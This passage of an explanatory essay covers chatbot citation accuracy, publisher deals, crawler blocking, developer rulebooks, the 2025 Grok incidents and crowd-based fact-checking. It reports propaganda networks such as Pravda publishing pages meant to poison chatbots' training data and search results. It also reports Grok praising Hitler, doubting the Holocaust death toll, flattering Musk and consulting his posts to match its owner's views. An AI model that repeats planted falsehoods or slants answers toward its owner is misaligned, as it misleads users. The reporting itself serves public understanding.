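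Chatbots that give more links don't seem to give better ones. On a second set of questions, Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11. About 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's.

### Which sources chatbots use

The choice of sources matters as much as the accuracy of the citations, and AI Overviews cite more credible sources than their reputation suggests. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1 by combining expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for sites on the first page of ordinary results for the same searches. Social media and other user-generated pages made up 14% of citations in overviews, but 41% of ordinary results.

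Google says its overviews draw on top web results, but nearly 30% of the sites they cited didn't appear on the first page of results. Those sites scored slightly higher for credibility than the ones that did, so Google seems to choose sources for overviews by a different and somewhat stricter standard, which it doesn't publish. However, the credibility scores cover only about 60% of the cited pages, and half of the searches were about sport.

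The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites in Oumi's study. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes a test in which Google's AI search features treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. A forum may be the best source on whether a particular dishwasher is noisy, but it is a poor one for a drug dose. If a chatbot cites forums and medical sources in the same way, readers have to notice the difference themselves.

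The evidence that weak sources cause wrong answers is thin. In Oumi's study, accurate answers cited Facebook 5% of the time and inaccurate ones 7%, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*. Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between the credibility of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims. Better sources would reduce errors that come from false pages, but they wouldn't stop a model from adding claims that the pages don't contain.

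Users' preferences may also push developers toward less reliable sources. In Search Arena, people were somewhat more likely to prefer answers that cited social media and community blogs, and less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues found that users sometimes had good reason to reject an answer citing Wikipedia, because an encyclopedia article is often too broad for the question or too old to cover a recent event.

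### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

Publishers have some control over which pages a chatbot can use. They can sell the AI company a license, usually with a direct feed of articles, or block its *crawler*, the program that collects pages, by listing it in the site's robots.txt file. The Tow Center's test included publishers that had done each, and neither choice had a reliable effect in February 2025.

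*Time* had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, and the chatbots identified its articles more accurately than most publishers' articles. The owner of the *San Francisco Chronicle* also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of ten excerpts from its partner, the *Texas Tribune*. A deal gives the chatbot access to an article, but the search system still has to find it and the model has to cite it correctly.

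Blocking crawlers didn't reliably keep publishers' articles out of chatbot answers either. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked its crawler. That doesn't prove it ignored the blocks, since articles spread through quotations and copies. For example, *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of one of its articles. Robots.txt isn't legally binding, and three of the eight chatbots used crawlers whose names weren't public, so publishers couldn't block them by name.

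Microsoft's Copilot used the same crawler as the Bing search engine, so a publisher could not block Copilot without also disappearing from Bing. None of the 20 publishers blocked that crawler. Google offered a separate control for Gemini, and ten of the publishers used it to block Gemini.

When blocking does work, it can make answers worse. If a careful newspaper blocks crawlers and a careless one doesn't, the chatbot can cite only the careless one. The careful newspaper may still have good reason to block them, because advertising earns nothing from readers who stop at the summary, and Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews. They fear a downward spiral in which publishers lose income and produce less original reporting, and the overviews then have to rely on weaker pages. Nobody has yet shown this happening, though the fall in clicks makes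 the loss of income plausible.

### False pages written for chatbots

Some people publish false material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on a Moscow-based network of sites called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded that the network mainly aimed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. The articles could do this by entering the text on which developers train models, or by turning up in searches while a chatbot answers.

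In August 2025, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025).

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found chatbots using Russian propaganda as a source. NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited a site in a network of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. These citations would have passed a check for support alone, because the cited pages did contain the claim.

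Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding pages that mentioned the sanctions, according to *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (Poukhli, 2026). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names three of the chatbots in its title. Providing these summaries may be a serious failure to respect the sanctions, but a user who asks what RT is reporting and gets an accurate summary hasn't received a wrong answer. The test doesn't measure how often propaganda gets into answers to ordinary questions.

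NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) came closer to measuring that, and its results were more reassuring. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and ran the same searches on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

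An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did all three about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question. ChatGPT warned that the numbers reported for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

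NPR compared the chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even so, the chatbots failed less often. Overall, the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

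These results are compatible with the reports about Russian outlets. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. A count of citations does not distinguish answers that repeat a rumour from those that cite a site to show where the rumour began. Sources did seem to matter for Claude, whose failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. The sites may have misled it, or there may have been fewer reliable pages about those stories.

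A partly accurate answer can also do harm. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Its answer attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video that imitated the magazine. The answer included a caveat that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR didn't count this as a debunking, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before the caveat.

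Google objected that questions like these are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The questions are unusual, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. Thirty questions are also too few to rank the chatbots reliably. More importantly, NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, so the test provides little evidence about how chatbots handle rumours that no journalist has looked into. A chatbot may find only the false version of those.

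### When good pages are missing

Such gaps make chatbots less accurate even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A retrieval system generally returns the best matches it can find, and if all of them are bad, the model has to detect this and abstain or warn the user. If it answers anyway and links to one of them, the link makes the answer look better supported than it is.

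The gap may exist in one language but not another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had once answered him using a Turkish source, the only one that debunked a particular conspiracy theory. An ordinary English search would probably have missed it. But the language of a question can also skew the answer. A study in *Nature*, which NPR cites, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. NPR asked all its own questions in English.

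Caulfield advises users to ask the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and he finds that the second answer is usually better. But the chatbot can't find a page that nobody has written. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once the articles are in the models' training text, so a journalist who investigates an obscure rumour may help people who never visit the journalist's site.

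## Rules written by companies and governments

A chatbot that finds two conflicting pages needs some basis for choosing between them, and its developer supplies part of that basis in written rules. Newspaper editors similarly decide how many sources a claim needs and which disputes the paper stays out of. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, publish at least some of their rules. The US government has also written rules as a customer, and the Chinese government has done so as a regulator.

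These rules contain hardly any facts. An instruction to be truthful doesn't include New York's registration deadline. It can only affect how the model uses the information it has, such as whether it corrects a user who has the date wrong, expresses uncertainty, or gives more weight to a county website than to a forum.

### How a written rule reaches the model

Developers can turn a rule into training examples. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. To teach that rule, a developer could write a conversation in which a user asks, "The limit is 25 days, right?" and the chatbot replies that it has been ten days since 2023. After enough examples on different subjects, the model should also correct users on subjects the examples didn't cover. A model can also write some of the examples.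 Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses its rulebook to write practice conversations and to rank possible replies.

Developers can also use such rankings as a reward in training. The developer gives a grading model the rule and several replies, and the replies that best fit the rule get the highest scores. This resembles training on human feedback, except that the scores are based on a written rule instead of raters' preferences. A grading model that learned only the old deadline can apply the rule faithfully and still reward the wrong date.

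A company can use a system prompt to correct a chatbot's answers without retraining the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an example from August, when Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a notice about a suspension under US export controls. The events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, so without the notice Claude might have denied them. Anthropic told the model to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly", withhold its opinions and look for newer information when it could search. The correction is sensible, but Anthropic had a stake in the dispute it was describing. The notice refers users to a linked statement or Anthropic's own site for more information.

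One instruction in the system prompt can greatly affect a chatbot's accuracy. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, most of the model's final answers were correct when the system prompt prioritized accuracy, but very few were correct when it prioritized agreement.

Training is slower and less predictable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives several reasons the company's models don't fully follow its rules. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI therefore treats the spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. It has published a set of tests that covers as many of the spec's assertions as possible. Newer models comply more often, though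 a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organising it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

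Truthfulness and objectivity are strong defaults, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction, such as a novelist's request for a narrator who believes the Earth is flat. The model must not assume that a user wants a particular perspective because it thinks they would like to hear it, so a user who merely seems to believe the Earth is flat should still get the truth.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found OpenAI's "red-line" principles unchanged from the old version. These include a promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in the company's own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies that build assistants on OpenAI's models. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version allowed those companies to give the model a role or a style but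 not to push a hidden agenda while presenting it as neutral.

Anthropic is stricter about lying. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, makes honesty nearly absolute and rules out even the white lies that many people consider polite, though role-play and persuasive essays that a user requests don't count as lies. The main reason, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people must be able to trust AI systems as they become more capable and influential. Claude must also be calibrated, meaning that its confidence should follow the evidence even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body.

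xAI's published prompts for Grok are much shorter. The version of May 2025, which the technology site TechYes quotes, describes Grok as "extremely skeptical" and tells it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A version from that July adds that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints from the media and from users of X to be biased. xAI often changes these prompts, so the 2025 wording illustrates its approach and may not match the instructions Grok has now.

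Anthropic and xAI both allow their models to disagree with officials, but Anthropic asks for calibration while xAI asks for extreme scepticism. A calibrated model needs evidence to doubt a claim as well as to believe it. A model told to be extremely sceptical doubts official sources by default, which makes its answers worse on any subject where those sources are usually right, such as election dates.

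OpenAI says its models should be objective on contested questions unless someone explicitly asks them to take a side. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give balanced information and not to volunteer opinions on subjects such as the ethics of abortion, but they add that this doesn't excuse "false balance" where the evidence is clear. Grok's July 2025 prompt went further than either by allowing the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and give a non-partisan one.

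Written rules help least in hard cases, where people most need them. OpenAI says the examples in its spec are mostly hard cases near an important boundary, but Mowshowitz objects that many of the new ones have obvious answers. An example about a flat Earth doesn't show a model what to do when two official pages disagree about a postmark.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

In February 2025, xAI instructed its new Grok 3 model to avoid sources that named Elon Musk, the company's owner, or President Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation (VentureBeat, *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*). Users found the instruction when they asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and read its working notes. xAI removed it, and a co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Willison quotes the co-founder's defense of the company's openness: "users should be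 able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do."

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter reviews and published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* calls this a first for a leading AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing Claude's prompts since 2024.

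In the same week, Grok told a user that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered by Nazi Germany, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. When people objected, it attributed this answer to the change of 14 May. The change may have been the cause, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence of that.

The worst episode came on 7 and 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, traced the problem to old instructions that an update had reactivated for about 16 hours, and deleted them. They included directions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the sentence about offending people and didn't find it. The company had been updating the public copy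 by hand, and he recommended automatic updates.

A week later, xAI fixed a subtler fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had posted, apparently to match the company's view. None of xAI's published instructions called for this. In a prompt from that month, xAI told Grok to distrust outside sources about its own identity and preferences.

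In 2025, the *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok to measure how xAI's changes had affected its answers. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had shifted to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third of them had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues.

Grok looked balanced in a different kind of test, which Anthropic ran in November 2025. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and had Claude judge whether the two replies were equally helpful. Grok 4 treated the sides alike in 96% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and GPT-5 in 89%. All three models are now old, and Anthropic used its own model as the judge. The result is compatible with the newspaper's, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still give a slanted answer to a direct question.

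That same month, Grok praised Musk extravagantly, telling users, for example, that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative questions. By then, xAI had also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes.

### Truthfulness as a government requirement

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget put the order into practice that December with its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Under the memo, the first condition, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information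 is incomplete or contradictory.

The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from *intentionally* building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This leaves two large gaps, because the rule doesn't cover an unintended slant picked up from training text, and it lets developers disclose a slant instead of removing it.

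The order itself isn't neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" as one of that ideology's concepts. Psychologists have published a great deal of research on whether people have unconscious biases and how much these affect behaviour, which are partly empirical questions. A cautious developer might have its model play down that research, but doing so would conflict with the first condition.

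The memo relies mainly on paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that agencies must write transparency requirements into their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they should ask vendors for a usage policy, technical descriptions of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers, none of which measures how often the model is right. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts and had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal policies. In a May letter on its own purchasing, the Department of Energy (2026) treated both principles as requirements that agencies must enforce.

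China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, regulate chatbots offered to the public. A draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. Content must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not undermine national unity or incite people to overthrow the state.

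A 2024 technical standard describes how developers test for this. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by refusing everything political. For specialised services such as medicine, the standard also counts content as inaccurate if it seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding, which is close to the opposite of Grok's instruction to distrust the mainstream.

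Political conditions can make a chatbot less informative without making it say anything false. In January 2025, journalists asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and it declined to discuss it. The AA-Omniscience benchmark would score that reply as an abstention, the same as an honest "I don't know", although the model may well have learned the answer.

### Whether there should be a central editor

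One argument for a central editor is that chatbots already have one. Someone chooses the training text, instructs the raters and decides when a model should decline to answer, whether or not they write down their reasons. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the limits should be, and the model would set them. Published rules also help users tell whether a chatbot's behaviour is a fault or a policy. When Grok started talking about South Africa, xAI could hardly defend this as intended, because the company had promised a truth-seeking chatbot.

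The main objection is scale. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asks about a subject whose rules the company has just changed, 1.2 million people a week get the new answer. They get it in private, whereas everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page. People caught Grok's worst errors quickly partly because it posted them on X, where anyone could read them, so a slant in private conversations might last much longer.

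A company that writes rules for its chatbot has its own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three general goals. A company can also change its rules without anyone else's consent. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* accepts this for now, arguing that it is too early to make such a document hard to amend and that circumstances will change quickly.

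The number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust is a good test of these arguments because historians have settled it at about six million, using Nazi records and population figures from before and after the war. When Grok expressed doubt about this figure, anyone could show that it was wrong without asking xAI for its rules. Having a central editor also made the error easier to fix, since one change could correct the answer for everyone. The best rule for questions like this is the one in Claude's constitution, to state clearly what the evidence clearly shows.

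An answer to a question of value can't be checked against an archive or census. On 10 July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, according to the *New York Times*, Grok's answer was low fertility. The birth rate is a fact, but whether low fertility is a bigger threat than misinformation depends on what someone values in Western civilisation. Grok presented its owner's view in the same tone as a fact. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, a chatbot should instead set out several answers and the reasons people give for them. That limits the owner's influence, though somebody still has to decide which answers to include.

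The most important power, then, is deciding which questions are settled. An owner can present a preference as settled fact, as in the fertility example, and a government can make an established fact too sensitive to discuss, as China does with 1989. Published rules are better than secret ones because outsiders can test a chatbot against them. But xAI's published prompts left out its sentence about political correctness, so outsiders have to test the answers as well as read the rules.

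### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public list put more weight on objective, balanced information. A small model trained on the public list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2024, Anthropic added only one principle from the project to Claude's rules, on respect for disability rights.

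OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the February 2025 revision of its spec. Later that year, it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank replies to sensitive requests, then looked for places where their rankings disagreed with the spec. In its September 2025 release notes, OpenAI attributes "several other improvements" to this process, alongside clearer wording on when a model should keep its instructions confidential. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with the October 2026 revision, the company is again asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

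In these exercises the company chose the questions and decided which suggestions to accept, so the public could only advise. The exercises also suit rules that depend on people's preferences better than rules that depend on facts. A survey can show whether people want a chatbot to volunteer its opinion on abortion, but it can't establish New York's registration deadline.

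## When the judgement of many people tracks the truth

People can sometimes find out New York's registration deadline by taking a vote, even though the vote doesn't set the deadline. If enough people answer independently, and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certain to be right. Platforms that ask users to rate claims rely on this, as does anyone who asks several chatbots the same question and believes the most common answer.

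### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the result behind this idea in 1785. His jury theorem has three premises:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p, which is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose the question is whether the deadline is 24 October, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right. With three voters, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. The same calculation for larger groups, and for voters who are right only 40% of the time, gives these results:

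| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As the group grows, the first column of results approaches 100% and the second approaches 0%. The votes alone don't show which column applies, because a group of 101 splits about 60 to 40 in both cases.

### How real crowds break the premises

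Most questions have more than two possible answers, which can help the crowd because the right answer only has to be more popular than each wrong one. If 40% of people correctly say 24 October, 30% say 9 October and 30% say 30 October, a large group will pick the right date even though most of its members are wrong. But a wrong date can win if enough people make the same mistake, such as answering 9 October because they used New York's old 25-day rule.

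A shared misconception like this pushes p below one half, and asking more people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Plain ignorance does much less damage. Suppose 11 of 101 voters know the answer to a specialist question and the other 90 toss a coin. The guesses split roughly evenly, so the 11 informed votes usually decide the result, and the majority is right about 88% of the time. If each of the 90 instead has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority is right less than a quarter of the time.

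Independence is the hardest premise to meet. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters copy one website, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently, which makes the group right 98% of the time. Overall, the group is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 98% of the time, or about 79%. Even a million voters couldn't get past 80%, because half the time they would be only as accurate as the website.

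Voters who can see each other's answers may copy them without meaning to. Suppose they vote in turn, each with a 60% chance of being right alone, and everyone follows the crowd once one answer is two votes ahead. This rule is sensible for each person, since a two-vote lead is better evidence than one private hunch. But the early votes then decide the result, and the majority is right only about 69% of the time (0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²)), however many people vote.

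The theorem also doesn't account for how voters are selected, and online fact-checkers usually select themselves. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 213 million ratings from Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write and rate corrections to posts. A small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and note writers tended to write notes that matched their own politics (a correlation of 0.54). Volunteers also more often check claims made by people they disagree with, according to research cited in *Trust the crowd*.

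An organised group can exploit open voting. If 12 of the 101 voters always choose the wrong answer and the rest still have a 60% chance of being right, the majority's success rate drops from 98% to about 74%. A platform can make this harder by inviting randomly chosen users to rate a claim. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes approved by people who usually disagree.

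### Weighting voters by reliability

Some raters are more accurate than others, and in 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. The method requires the same people to judge many questions.

Suppose three people judge a long list of claims, half of them true. One person is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the most accurate person calls a claim true and the other two call it false, the odds that it is true are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1, so the claim is 80% likely to be true even though the majority called it false.

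The method has to work out those success rates for itself:

1. It takes the majority verdicts as a provisional answer key. Against this key, the best rater scores 82% and the other two score 76%.
2. It uses these scores to calculate how likely each claim is to be true.
3. It scores the raters again, using those probabilities in place of the majority verdicts.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers settle. With enough claims, they settle near the real rates of 90% and 60%.

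The full version keeps separate error rates for each correct answer, because one rater may be too ready to believe claims and another too ready to reject them.

Dawid and Skene's method fails when raters share their errors. If the two weaker raters copy each other, they form the majority every time and score 100% against the provisional key. The best rater agrees with them on only 58% of claims, so the method gives the weaker raters the most weight. The method also has little data for estimating each person's accuracy when each has judged only a few claims. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a plain majority vote did better than the method even with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

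### The surprisingly popular answer

Another way to correct a crowd's answer works on a single question and needs no record of the voters' past performance. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, since both sides were about equally sure.

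Participants also predicted how others would vote. Those who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who answered no mostly knew about Harrisburg and expected to be outvoted. Both groups therefore predicted a high share of yes votes. The actual share was lower, so "no" was more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

Prelec and colleagues explain the logic with two imaginary worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't, and 60% say yes. Voters know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere in between. If they initially consider both worlds equally likely, a yes voter predicts 78% and a no voter 66%. In the second world, the average prediction is about 73%. The actual yes vote of 60% is 13 points lower, which shows that the correct answer is no.

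Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. A typical professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for every member.

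The rule works only if an informed minority knows it is a minority. New York's deadline looks like a good case, since people who know about the ten-day deadline can guess that others remember the old one. If nobody has the relevant knowledge, the rule can't help. An economist pointed out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if people have no idea how others will vote and predict an even split, the result is just the majority answer.

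Real voters can also mislead the rule. If 20% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects the figure to be 10%, the rumour is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. A group that wants this result can make it more likely by entering dishonestly low predictions of the rumour's popularity. Prelec and colleagues propose to discourage this by paying people for accurate predictions.

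### Lay people as fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested a crowd on 207 articles supplied by Facebook, whose software had picked them out for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online. The crowd was 1,128 Americans from an online job site, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's name.

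The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (such as true, misleading or false) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. A politically balanced crowd of eight people who saw the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which isn't significantly lower than 0.62. Crowds that didn't see the name needed 12 people to reach that level. A crowd of 22 people who saw the name reached 0.66. The researchers estimated that ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

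This comparison slightly overstates how well the crowd did, because an average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than one fact-checker's score and is therefore easier to match. If the three count equally, the crowd's correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with any one of them, slightly below the 0.62 the fact-checkers reached with each other. The crowd's result is still remarkable for people who spent about 36 seconds on each rating.

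Individual raters were often wrong. Democrats, people with more political knowledge and people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking agreed more with the professionals. But a crowd of only the better half did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd of 26, though it needed fewer people to do as well. We would expect this from the theorem if the weaker raters' errors are mostly independent.

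Crowds did worse in a second experiment. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had about 90 Americans and several professional fact-checkers judge each of 135 popular articles from sites known for publishing false stories, all within 72 hours of publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the truth, as they explain in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Ordinary crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, close to the professionals' 69.4% on the same subset of articles.

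The two studies differ in ways that bear on the theorem's premises. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the truth had had time to spread. Godel and colleagues used new articles, most of them from publishers that try to make even their false stories convincing. A convincing fake misleads many readers in the same direction, which lowers p and correlates their errors. Godel's participants also read the whole article, which may have given a false story more chance to persuade them. Neither study varied these things one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most. For a chatbot developer, the safer assumption is that lay crowds can judge familiar claims cheaply but are a poor check on new rumours.

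### SAFE

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere compared paid human annotators with a program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which used a language model and Google searches to grade long answers claim by claim. They ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that the annotators had labelled for an earlier project, and it agreed with the annotators on 72% of them.

The researchers then looked up the facts themselves for a random 100 of the disagreements. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the annotators in 19. If the same proportions hold for all the disagreements, SAFE was wrong and the annotators right on about 5% of all the claims, and the reverse was true for about 21%. SAFE was about 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

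This was good evidence that a model with search could replace a hurried annotator, but not that it could be more accurate than a crowd. Most claims had only one annotator, so there was no vote. The annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could search the whole web. The check also left out the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the annotators agreed, so it would have missed any errors they shared. Developers have since come to use models with search routinely for grading, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

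### Whether several models make a crowd

When someone gets the same date from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, how strongly the agreement confirms the date depends on how often the three make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. The models studied are now old, but if the trend has continued, better models make fewer errors and have a larger proportion of them in common.

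Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics to turn such correlations into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

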